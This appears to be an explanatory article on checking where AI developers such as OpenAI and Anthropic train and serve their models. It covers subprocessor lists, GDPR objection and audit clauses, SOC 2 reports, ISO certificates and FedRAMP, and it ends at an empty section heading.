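# Verifying which cloud providers AI developers use for training and serving models

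## What it means to ask where an AI model is trained and served

Verifying which cloud providers an AI developer uses means checking, against evidence, whose computers trained a model and whose computers run it for users. The question arises because the companies behind the best-known models mostly rent their computers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates by a research group that tracks AI computing. They rent from cloud providers, which are companies that sell the use of computing capacity. These include large general clouds, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, as well as companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

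Azure was OpenAI's exclusive data-centre provider until January 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity*. By July 2026 OpenAI was naming six suppliers of cloud infrastructure for its customers' data. Anthropic buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and it has begun signing leases for data centres that additional partners will run for it, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's share prospectus. Developers use several providers partly because computing capacity is scarce. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because, in its chief executive's words, it had "run out of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing.

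Those machines do two different jobs, training and serving. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training is the computation that produces or changes them. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs very large amounts of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a narrower set of examples to adapt the model to a particular use. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer need not do all of this on one company's machines.

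Serving, or inference, is running the finished model to answer users' requests, which leaves its weights unchanged. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that a US commission on China prepared for Congress, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. But Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving, so finding out where only one of these happens would miss about half of the computing.

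Training and serving both take place in data centres, large facilities full of chips, servers and networking equipment. The boundaries of a data centre can be unclear. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb).

A cloud customer usually picks a region, which AWS describes as a physical location where it clusters data centres. AWS says each of its regions has at least three "availability zones", and each zone has one or more data centres and its own power and networking. Choosing a region therefore determines the part of the world where the work runs, and usually the country, but not the specific building.

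### The layers under one service

A single chatbot conversation can involve four companies: the developer that built the model, the cloud provider that rents computing capacity to the developer, the owner of the chips, and the owner of the building that houses them. One company often fills two or three of these roles, which is partly why public statements about where a model is trained and served are so hard to interpret.

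In 2024, Crusoe set out to design, build and operate a data centre at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, while Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years, buy around 400,000 Nvidia chips for it, and rent the computing power to OpenAI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting. Oracle is therefore both the cloud provider and the owner of the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user, and puts the site's computing power as of November 2026 at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

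Someone who read only the builder's announcement would have known none of that. Crusoe (2024) described its customer only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", which was accurate for the layer the announcement covered.

In Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it, whereas Microsoft owns the Fairwater site in Atlanta and both Microsoft and OpenAI use it. Because two companies use Fairwater, even a perfectly reliable description of the building's contents would not establish whose model was running there at a given time.

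Which layer matters most depends on the concern. A bank worried about its clients' files cares most about who controls the machines while they process those files. For someone worried about a power failure, the building's operator matters more. An export-control official looks first at the chips.

### Hosting claims

A hosting claim is a statement that a particular task for a particular model ran with a particular provider, in a particular place and period. Evidence that settles one of these five parts may be irrelevant to the others.

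Suppose a translation agency in Vienna has promised to keep a client's documents in the European Union. It uses a model through a cloud provider's service and has chosen the provider's Frankfurt region. The client asks for proof, and the agency shows its November invoice.

| Part of the claim | What the agency told its client | What the invoice settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A particular version, by name | The name under which the provider sold it |
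| Task | Serving: answering the agency's requests | Settled, since the provider charged for requests |
| Provider | The cloud provider | Who sold the service; whose machines did the work stays open |
| Place | Frankfurt | Which region the provider billed; where the machines stood stays open |
| Period | November | Settled |

The invoice establishes a fair amount for a single page, but location, which the client asked about, is one of the parts still unresolved. The invoice also provides no evidence about where the developer trained the model, which would be a second hosting claim with five parts of its own.

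Contracts worth billions leave the same kind of gap. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus on its agreements with Anthropic. They cover "access to compute capacity" at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That gives a provider, two places and a period. The passage contains no model and no task. Anthropic's Tom Brown filled in some of the rest when he wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", a remark that Techopedia reported. Now there is a task, serving, and a family of models, though no particular one. Whether Anthropic also trains anything there remains open: Brown's remark neither establishes it nor rules it out. (The prospectus does mention training at Colossus II. The model in question is Grok 5, which is SpaceX's own.)

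A contract between provider X and developer Y does not establish that Y trained model Z on X's machines. Y might use them only for serving, for experiments, or for another model, or might not have switched them on yet. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so a rented cluster can run training jobs for months without producing the weights of any model the public uses.

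Knowing the site also does not establish whether it is used for training or serving, since one site can do both. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon opened an $11 billion campus in late October 2025 for Anthropic to train and serve models. The Abilene site also handled both from the start, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*.

One good piece of evidence about a provider can show that it was used, but customers often want to know that a certain provider never handled their data. That is much harder to support because it requires an account of every machine that did the work over the whole period.

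### Two ways of buying a model

A business can buy access to a model directly from its developer. For example, it might sign a contract with OpenAI and send requests to OpenAI's API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program passes requests to another. OpenAI then decides which provider's machines will process them, and it may change that decision often without the customer noticing. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built what its prospectus describes as a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to different chips across its different clouds. The software is meant to hold down costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier.

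The other way is to buy through a cloud provider's own model service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which offers Claude along with models from other developers. The customer contracts with Amazon and pays through its Amazon bill, and Amazon normally runs a copy of the model on machines it controls. However, a provider could sell access to a model and pass requests to the developer, which would run the model itself.

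The answer therefore depends on the route, even when the model's name is the same. OpenAI's supplier list covers its own API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. A company that gets a GPT model from Microsoft has to consult Microsoft's documents instead. Neither route shows where the model was trained, since one provider can serve a model that the developer trained with another. Many people use models only through other products, such as help-desk or accounting software, whose makers obtained the model by one route or the other.

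### Who asks, and why

Customers ask mainly about serving, because that is when their data reaches the machines running the model. A customer who pays for fine-tuning on its own files has reason to ask about training too. The most common concern is confidentiality. For example, a law firm that enters details of client matters into a model wants to know which companies' staff and equipment handle the text.

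A data centre's location can affect both how long users wait for an answer and which legal rules apply to the data, as TechTarget's *Understand AWS Regions vs Availability Zones* explains. A customer worried about foreign governments needs to know both the provider and the location, because each can give a government a claim to jurisdiction. If an American company runs a data centre in Germany, the German government can claim jurisdiction over the site, and the US government can make a claim through the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, adds that such a claim does not necessarily bring control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

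Where a model is served also affects its exposure to outages. AWS warns that a customer who keeps all its virtual servers in one availability zone will have none available if that zone fails. Relying on a single cloud provider carries a similar risk. A company might pay both OpenAI and Anthropic so that it can use one if the other fails, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply both developers. A failure at one of these three could take down both services, depending on what each developer was serving there at the time. A developer can also lose a provider when a contract ends. Either side can terminate the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage that Willison quoted.

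Conflicts of interest are common in this market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first or "gain insight" into its business. Anthropic's customers may have similar concerns. A retailer that competes with Amazon might prefer to keep its pricing plans off Amazon's machines, even if the contract limits what Amazon can do with the plans.

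The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but a company that cannot buy these chips may still be able to rent them in a data centre abroad. To enforce rules against such rentals, regulators have to know which company is renting the chips and sometimes who owns it.

Financial supervisors care about who owes what to whom. In early November, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) described an amended filing in which Anthropic's computing commitments stood at $895.4 billion. At a site planned for OpenAI in Ohio, SoftBank's SB Energy will own the data centre, and Nvidia, the exclusive chip supplier, has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in conditional lease and power payments. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) predicted that the deal would revive fears of a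 "circular" bubble that puts the wider financial system at risk. If a developer stopped paying, the loss would fall on the landlord, chip owner, cloud provider or guarantor for that particular site. To work out who would bear it, a supervisor needs to identify the companies in these roles as well as the developer.

Finally, some governments want to oversee large training runs because of what the resulting models might be able to do. Their rules apply above a threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training and none to serving. Regulators therefore often ask first where a model was trained, which is often what matters least to customers. They also often have to rely on what AI companies report about themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through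 the Cloud*, argued that these reports may not always be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. They proposed using cloud providers as a second source. A provider already has billing records and basic technical data on how each customer uses its hardware, and it could keep and check these for the authorities, much as banks do with account holders' records.

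## Published lists of subprocessors

Customers who want to know which cloud providers may handle their data can start with the lists that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish online. The form of these lists comes largely from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about identifiable people, and distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use the data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. A recruitment firm that uses OpenAI's API to summarise job applications is a controller, and OpenAI is its processor. If OpenAI runs the model on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave is a subprocessor, a company that a processor engages to handle its customers' personal data.

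### How the law leads to a list

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation, which can be general or cover a particular supplier. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any "intended changes concerning the addition or replacement of other processors", so that the controller can object.

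The processor must also bind the new supplier by contract to the same data-protection obligations it has accepted. If the supplier fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller. The recruitment firm could therefore make a claim against OpenAI for a failure by CoreWeave, even though the firm has no contract with CoreWeave.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use general authorisation in their standard terms, which means a customer has to object if it wants to stop a change. This is unsurprising, because specific authorisation would require a developer to get approval from every business customer before moving them all to a new provider.

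SEQ Legal, a legal website, found it puzzling that Article 28 requires a processor with general authorisation to announce changes to its subprocessors but does not expressly require it to identify the ones it starts with. It also asked what an "opportunity to object" is. Article 28 does not define the term, so in practice the contract determines what happens after an objection.

### How much of the chain a controller must know

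CoreWeave may have suppliers that also handle the data, and those suppliers may have others. In July 2024, Denmark's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which mainly works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, whether a controller must identify all of these companies or only the first line. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor readily available at all times, however low the risk. This includes a name, an address, a contact person and a description of the work. The processor should provide this information unprompted, keep it up to date and actively notify the controller of changes, so editing a web page without notice would not be enough.

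The Board acknowledged that Article 28 does not spell this out, and relied partly on other duties in the GDPR. People have a right to ask a controller who has received their data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that they are usually entitled to the recipients' names. A rejected job applicant could ask the recruitment firm, which would then need the names from OpenAI. The firm would also need them to react quickly to a data breach, or to reach a company further down the chain if the one in between had become insolvent.

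Having the names is only the start. EDPB guidance also makes the controller responsible for verifying that each company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees of data protection, and leaves it the final decision on whether to accept a particular subprocessor. The controller may rely on what its processor tells it, but it should check further where the risk is high or the information looks incomplete. It can ask for the contracts between the processor and its subprocessors, although it need not do so routinely. The Board warned that contract clauses cannot by themselves demonstrate that a supplier keeps its promises. (Article 28 also gives controllers a right to audit.)

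The developers' public lists mostly name only direct subprocessors. Google Cloud is on both lists and publishes a subprocessor list of its own. That list includes Cognizant, for all Google Cloud Platform services, and Canonical, which provides technical support for one product from places including Brazil, Taiwan and the Isle of Man. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for both developers, lists affiliates in more than a dozen countries. To see the whole chain, the recruitment firm would have to get these names from OpenAI or collect them supplier by supplier. It would also have to work out which ones matter, because a support company on Google's list may never work with the machines that OpenAI rents.

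### What an objection achieves

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the data-protection terms that took effect in January 2026, gives customers 30 days from receiving notice of an additional subprocessor to object to it. OpenAI may give this notice by blog post or inside the product, and it emails only customers who have subscribed, so others could easily miss it.

Suppose the recruitment firm receives notice of a new cloud provider on 1 March. It has until 31 March to object. If it does, OpenAI must work with the firm and offer commercially reasonable alternatives. If OpenAI judges that none is feasible, or the two don't reach agreement within 30 days of OpenAI receiving the objection, either may terminate the services that depend on the new provider. OpenAI then refunds any fees the firm has prepaid for the period after termination. If the firm objects on the last day, this process can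 take until 30 April, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to keep the firm's data off the new provider's machines in the meantime. Because OpenAI can also terminate, a customer who objects in the hope of getting an alternative could lose the service.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* promises customers "reasonable notice" before a new subprocessor gets access to personal data, but does not specify a number of days. Customers have 15 days to object, up from ten in an earlier version (Anthropic, 2023). Objections must be based on reasonable privacy or security concerns, and customers who do not object in time are treated as having consented. If a customer objects, the two sides must look in good faith for a mutually acceptable solution. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's does not provide for termination or a refund if they fail to find one.

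An objection under either set of terms is therefore unlikely to keep a new provider out. At best it gives an ordinary customer a way to leave, though a very large one may be able to negotiate something better. Objecting is less disruptive when the customer can drop one part of a service and keep the rest. BRYTER, a software company, offers Claude inside its product under terms called *Addendum Claude*, which let customers in certain cases stop using Claude immediately and continue with the other available models. An OpenAI customer who objects to a cloud provider can't easily avoid it by switching to another OpenAI product, because OpenAI lists each of its cloud suppliers for the API and for all three business and education editions of ChatGPT.

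### OpenAI's list in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* of 30 April 2025 included 12 outside companies, and Microsoft was the only one providing cloud infrastructure. The 9 July 2026 version, *Sub-processor list*, has 19 companies, including all of the original 12. Five of the seven additions provide cloud infrastructure, including Cerebras, which also makes AI chips.

| Cloud infrastructure supplier | April 2025 | July 2026 |
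|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 countries | 23 countries |
| CoreWeave | Not listed | Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Oracle | Not listed | Brazil, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States |
| Google | Not listed | Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom, United States |
| Amazon Web Services | Not listed | United States |
| Cerebras | Not listed | Canada, United States |

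By mid-July 2025, about eleven weeks after the April version, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave were suppliers alongside Microsoft, Reuters reported. A compliance officer still relying on the April list at the end of the summer would have missed three of the four cloud providers.

Entries for existing subprocessors also changed. Microsoft's seven extra countries are Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and Spain. In 2025, Accenture provided only customer support, from Canada and the Philippines. By 2026 it also moderated content, and OpenAI had added the United States to Accenture's locations. Such changes can matter to a customer as much as a new supplier does. OpenAI promises notice of any change to the list, but customers have a right to object only to an "additional" subprocessor. Under that clause, a customer apparently could not object to Microsoft processing its data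 in a newly listed country.

The listed countries sometimes help narrow down the provider. Microsoft is the only cloud infrastructure supplier that OpenAI lists for Germany, so if a customer had good evidence that a model processed its request there, the list would point to Microsoft. The same evidence for the United Kingdom would leave four candidates, and for the United States all six. Working out the country from the provider is even harder, because only Amazon is listed with a single country.

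Suppliers that do not provide computing capacity also matter to a law firm worried about confidentiality, because some of them employ people who may read customers' text. TaskUs, in the Philippines, handles customer support and content moderation. OpenAI says it may share samples of content with its moderation suppliers when its models flag that content as breaking its policies. It exempts API customers with "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their requests, from processing by Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder. The exemption does not extend to the cloud providers, because a request has to reach a machine before a model can answer it, even if nobody stores it afterwards.

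### Anthropic's list and the location "Worldwide"

In July 2024, Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* contained 11 companies. Google and Amazon provided the main cloud infrastructure, and the list gave the location for both as the United States. It also listed Cloudflare as cloud infrastructure, with the location "Worldwide".

Anthropic announced three additions to its list of subprocessors on 26 March 2026. One was Microsoft Azure, "which provides cloud infrastructure for all Anthropic products (Worldwide)", according to the announcement as quoted that day by the forum user tencentshill in *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes*. Azure joined Google and Amazon rather than replacing them, and the announcement did not indicate how much work each would do. These facts do not support another user's conclusion that every Azure outage would also cause an Anthropic outage.

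ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, copied the list in July 2026, when it had 20 companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each provide cloud infrastructure for all products, and the location for each is now "Worldwide". All three were still listed in mid-October, according to ConductAtlas.

"Worldwide" rules out no country, so the entry is much less useful than OpenAI's lists of countries. The EDPB expects a processor to provide each subprocessor's location so that the controller can decide whether to authorise it, and it is hard to see how a controller could assess the risks of sending data abroad from that one word. Anthropic is somewhat more specific in *Where are your servers located?*, which covers its commercial products. It says that by default it may route customers' traffic to the US, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, and that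 it stores data in the US. Customers can agree to a different arrangement or choose where their traffic is routed. Anthropic may also process data for safety reviews, support and incident response wherever it or its affiliates operate.

The authoritative version of Anthropic's subprocessor list is on its Trust Center, a website for its security and compliance documents, where customers can also subscribe to updates. The schedule of subprocessors in Anthropic's contract terms consists only of a link to this list, so the list can change while the contract stays the same. Saving a dated copy lets a customer establish later which companies were on it.

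Companies tend to overwrite their old subprocessor lists, as StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) points out, so outside trackers can help fill in the history. StackPosture counted 18 companies on Anthropic's list on 10 June 2026. By 9 July, two more had been added, Persona and Yoti, which check the identities of people with consumer accounts.

These copies can be misleading, however. StackPosture's "First seen" column gives 10 June 2026 for every company, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic had already named both by July 2024, so the date appears to be when StackPosture's record began. On 21 July ConductAtlas logged a change to Anthropic's list, but only the page layout had changed, and the list still had the same 20 companies.

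Its October summary, which a language model wrote and no person read, has a more serious problem: it contradicts itself. According to the summary, every Anthropic product sends data through at least three major clouds, yet Palantir's government cloud is the "exclusive" handler of data from Claude for Government. The first claim is also a misreading of the list. Anthropic may use any of the three clouds for any product, but each customer's data does not necessarily pass through all of them.

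### What a list can support

A subprocessor list is better evidence of which providers a developer may use than of which it has used. For a particular request, it gives only a set of possible providers and, in OpenAI's case, possible countries. The lists name products, such as the API, but not models, so a customer cannot tell from the lists whether two models available through the same product run with the same provider. They also don't identify regions or data centres. Comparing two dated versions shows only that the list changed at some point between them. OpenAI's customers can tell that Google was added between the end of April and the middle of July 2025, but not when a Google machine first handled their data.

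The task listed for a provider is also unclear. "Cloud infrastructure" could mean running a model, storing conversations or keeping backups. OpenAI lists Amazon for the United States, which means that Amazon may handle customers' data there, but not necessarily that Amazon's machines run any of OpenAI's models.

A subprocessor list may omit the cloud providers that a developer uses for training. OpenAI defines its subprocessors as companies that process customer data in connection with its services, and a cloud provider could host an entire pretraining run without receiving any customer data. That provider would have no reason to be on the list, however large its contract. If a customer supplies fine-tuning files that contain personal data, the provider that runs the fine-tuning is handling that data for the customer and belongs on the list, but its entry would look the same as that of a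 provider that only serves models.

The restriction to personal data also matters for serving. In its contract terms, Anthropic uses "customer data" for anything a customer submits, but defines a subprocessor as a company that processes customers' personal data. The duty to name subprocessors therefore does not strictly cover submissions that contain no personal data, which may include a retailer's pricing plans or a software company's source code. In practice, these are probably processed on the same machines as everything else, since separating them would be difficult.

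People with consumer accounts learn less from these lists than businesses do. OpenAI's main list mentions the paid consumer plans, Plus and Pro, only for web pages that users create with ChatGPT, and it does not mention the free version. OpenAI's separate *Ad Tools Sub-Processor List* covers its advertising tools. Article 28 covers processors acting for a controller. When a developer decides for itself how to use people's data, it is the controller and the cloud provider is its processor, so it needs no business customer's authorisation.

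SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would serve Pro and Max subscribers from Colossus 1. Anthropic's subprocessor list includes entries for consumer plans, but the July 2026 copy did not include SpaceX.

A subprocessor list is the developer's own statement, and the GDPR does not require anyone else to confirm it before publication. It is still stronger evidence than a press release, because a developer that sent a business customer's personal data to an unlisted provider without notice would be breaking its contract and, where the GDPR applies, probably the law. A developer also has little to gain from naming a supplier it does not use, so a listed name is fairly good evidence that the developer at least plans to use that company. A missing name is weaker evidence that the developer does not use a company.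 CoreWeave is not on the July copy of Anthropic's list, which amounts to a promise that CoreWeave does not handle the personal data of Anthropic's business customers. A customer could hold Anthropic responsible for breaking that promise, but would first have to find out, and customers cannot see the machines that answer their requests.

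## Audit rights and third-party assurance reports

A business customer that wants more than a developer's own list of subprocessors can audit the developer or read a report by an auditor the developer hired. Most contracts encourage customers to use the report.

### What the contracts allow

The GDPR gives controllers a right to audit their processors, and developers' data-processing terms attach conditions to it. Anthropic lets a customer audit its controls and its compliance with those terms, either directly or through an outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic sets no notice period, but the two sides must first agree on the start date, scope and duration, so Anthropic has some power to delay. A customer can normally audit once every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a breach of the terms or a regulator requires it. The customer pays for the audit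 and usually covers Anthropic's reasonable costs. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* give schools the same right in the same words, though few schools seem likely to pay for an audit.

OpenAI also allows one audit a year at the customer's expense, but only to the extent that data-protection law requires it. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling the customer's personal data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI "may instead make available to Customer a summary of the Audit Reports", so a customer that asks for an audit could receive only a summary of one done by someone else.

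Under the French developer Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), a customer may inspect the company on site only if the documents cannot reasonably satisfy the customer. The customer must give at least 90 days' notice and choose the auditor jointly with Mistral, and the auditor may report only findings relevant to that customer. The notice period is long for this market, given that OpenAI added three cloud suppliers in less than 90 days in 2025.

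An audit could still reveal a lot about which cloud providers a developer uses for serving. The developers' terms include promises about subprocessors, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the developer's cloud invoices and routing records and compare them with the published subprocessor list. But the audit would take place at the developer, because the customer has no contract with the cloud provider. It would reveal little about pretraining, because the terms cover only customers' data.

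The findings also stay private, so one customer's audit is of little use to other customers. OpenAI and Mistral treat findings as confidential, and Anthropic's customers may use them only to meet their own regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is keeping to the terms.

A developer that wants to inspect its cloud provider faces similar conditions. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* counts reading Google's certificates and audit reports as an audit. Google allows an inspection only where privacy law requires one, and it may charge a fee and object to the customer's choice of auditor. Developers that spend billions on computing have probably negotiated better terms. The standard terms also let Google process data in any country where it or its subprocessors have facilities, unless it has made a separate commitment about location. A customer that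 is itself a processor can request Google's audit reports on behalf of its own customers, which helps companies further down the chain.

Audit rights also depend on how a customer buys the model. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, customers who reach Claude through another company's platform are under that platform's terms, so they cannot rely on Anthropic's audit clause. EU banks can often get stronger audit rights than other customers, because EU financial-sector rules require such rights for important services.

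### Inside a SOC 2 report

Developers most often offer a SOC 2 report. SOC originally stood for Service Organization Control, and the Journal of Accountancy describes SOC reports as internal-control reports that help users assess the risks of an outsourced service. A control is a rule or procedure that a company uses to keep its promises, such as requiring a manager's approval before an engineer can see customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created three types of report. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, SOC 2 covers security and related matters, and SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 for the public.

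In its *Security Measures*, OpenAI promises yearly outside audits, including SOC 2, and "summary details" on reasonable request. Recipients of full reports usually have to keep them confidential. Salesforce, which offers OpenAI's models in its own products, makes OpenAI's report available under Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* terms, which a reader has to accept on behalf of their whole company.

A SOC 2 report starts with a system description, written by the company's management, that covers the service, the infrastructure and software behind it, the people who run it, and the data it handles. This is usually the most useful part for questions about hosting. But the company decides which of its services the report covers. A developer can have its API audited and leave out its training clusters, and the auditor will have no reason to examine them.

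The next thing to check is the date or period the report covers. A Type I report describes the controls on a single date. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout it.

The auditor then collects evidence, mostly by sampling. Suppose a developer requires engineers to send customers' requests only to approved cloud accounts. Engineers changed the routing settings 2,000 times during the year, and the auditor checks 25 of those changes against the approved list. If 20 of the 2,000 changes broke the rule, the auditor has about a 78% chance of missing all of them. Sampling is good at finding controls that fail often, but much worse at finding the rare exceptions that matter to a customer who needs to know that a certain provider never handled its data.

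Finally, the auditor gives an **opinion**, which appears at the front of the report. A clean, or unqualified, opinion on a Type II report means that, in all material respects, the description is fair and the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively during the period. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the opinion is qualified or adverse. A report with a clean opinion can still list smaller exceptions, so the test results are worth reading too.

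The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 controls fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (appendix published by the US Department of Labor, 2022). Location is not one of them, so an auditor will look at it only if the company has made it part of a promise or a control.

### Whether the auditor tests the cloud provider

An audited company often depends on other companies to keep its promises. In a SOC report, these are called subservice organisations, and the audit firm Linford & Company gives a cloud host as an example. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, the term covers only suppliers whose controls the company needs to meet its own objectives. A cloud provider that hosts only pretraining may therefore be missing from the report, because the service that customers buy does not depend on its controls.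 It is missing from the subprocessor list for much the same reason.

The inclusive method is one of two ways to treat a subservice organisation, such as a cloud provider, in an assurance report. Under this method, the company's description also covers the provider's services and controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the auditor tests the provider's controls and puts the results in section four of the report, next to the company's own results.

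Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the provider's controls. The description names the provider and says its controls are excluded, and the auditor's opinion repeats the exclusion, according to Ciferi, whose guide covers a parallel international standard. The auditor still checks how the company monitors its provider. For example, the company's controls might require someone to read the provider's own SOC 2 report every year and follow up on any problems. The auditor would look for evidence that this happened, but would not visit the provider.

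The inclusive method gives customers more information, but it requires the provider's cooperation. The audit firm Schellman cites difficulty getting that cooperation as a reason to carve a provider out. A large cloud provider could hardly take part in every customer's audit, so a developer that rents from one will almost always carve it out.

A customer then has to collect the missing reports separately. For the recruitment firm that uses OpenAI's API, that could mean OpenAI's report and one from each of OpenAI's six cloud infrastructure suppliers, covering up to seven different periods. Google's report would describe Google's controls in general, without identifying the machines OpenAI rents or what OpenAI runs on them.

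Identifying the provider does not establish which country the data is processed in, either. Mistral had limited its handling of personal data on Google Cloud to Ireland, but in February 2025 it added the United States (Schneider, 2025, *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*). A carve-out report that named Google Cloud could have been identical before and after this change. In the same update, Mistral narrowed its promise to notify customers, which then covered only added or replaced subprocessors.

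### A second cloud after the period ends

Suppose an insurer in Dublin is considering a developer whose latest SOC 2 Type II report, issued in August 2026 with a clean opinion, covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The report's system description names one cloud provider, Cloud A, and excludes Cloud A's controls from the audit. On 1 September, the developer adds Cloud B to its subprocessor list and starts sending part of its traffic to Cloud B.

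In November the insurer requests and receives the latest report, which is accurate but does not include Cloud B. The next report will cover the year to 30 June 2027 and probably come out that August. For about eleven months, the newest report available will therefore omit a provider that may be handling the insurer's data. During that time, the subprocessor list is the better guide, even though no auditor has checked it.

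Companies often cover such gaps with a bridge letter, in which management states that its controls have not changed materially since the report's period ended. The auditor does not check this letter. Management also might not consider a new cloud provider a material change if it applies the same controls with that provider.

Anthropic's customers may have been in this position in the spring of 2026. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a third-party directory, dates Anthropic's SOC 2 report to 1 July 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that Azure would provide infrastructure for all its products. If the July report was still the latest, it was almost nine months old by then.

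New data centres may have no past period to audit. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) that customers in this market often buy a future service from a site that is unfinished or still lacks power. It advises them to check whether the provider is ready to deliver, since the usual review of past performance may not be enough.

### ISO certificates and FedRAMP

Developers also advertise certification under International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud security, personal data in public clouds, and privacy management. TrustAtlas lists ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for Anthropic.

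ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. An outside certification body checks that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and corrects what goes wrong. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. It includes a statement of scope and often some addresses. If a company rents its computers, the addresses may be only those of its own offices. A cloud provider's certificate may list data centres, which helps to establish who runs a site but not which developer is using it.

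ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It covers training more fully because its controls include documenting the computing resources an AI system relies on. If the certified scope includes model development, the auditor could see records of where training took place. The public certificate would not contain those records, though, and two developers with entirely different cloud providers could hold almost identically worded certificates.

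FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, is more specific. A company seeking approval must define a boundary around its system. Under the programme's traditional process, it also submits diagrams, an inventory of what the boundary contains, and a list of the outside services the system connects to. An independent assessor tests what is inside the boundary. Afterwards, the company must keep reporting on the system and follow a set procedure for significant changes. Serving a model from a second cloud would normally be such a change, so the insurer's problem is less likely to arise with FedRAMP than with a SOC 2 report.

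The boundary also limits what can be inferred from the authorisation. If an agency uses a model through a cloud provider's authorised service, the boundary covers the provider's system, and the developer's own API may run elsewhere. Similarly, the authorisation of a separate government edition does not show where the commercial edition runs. The model usually enters the boundary as finished weights, so the training cluster is outside it. Anyone can look up which services are authorised, but the detailed security documents are mainly for agencies.

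| Document | Does it fix the place of training? | Does it fix the place of serving? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | No, unless the description includes the training systems | Partly: it usually names the main provider for a past period, but seldom the site |
| ISO 27001 certificate | No | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | No, though the auditor may see records of it | No, though the auditor may see records of it |
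| FedRAMP authorisation | No, in most cases | Yes for the authorised system, in documents that few outsiders can read |

### What guidelines for AI audits ask for

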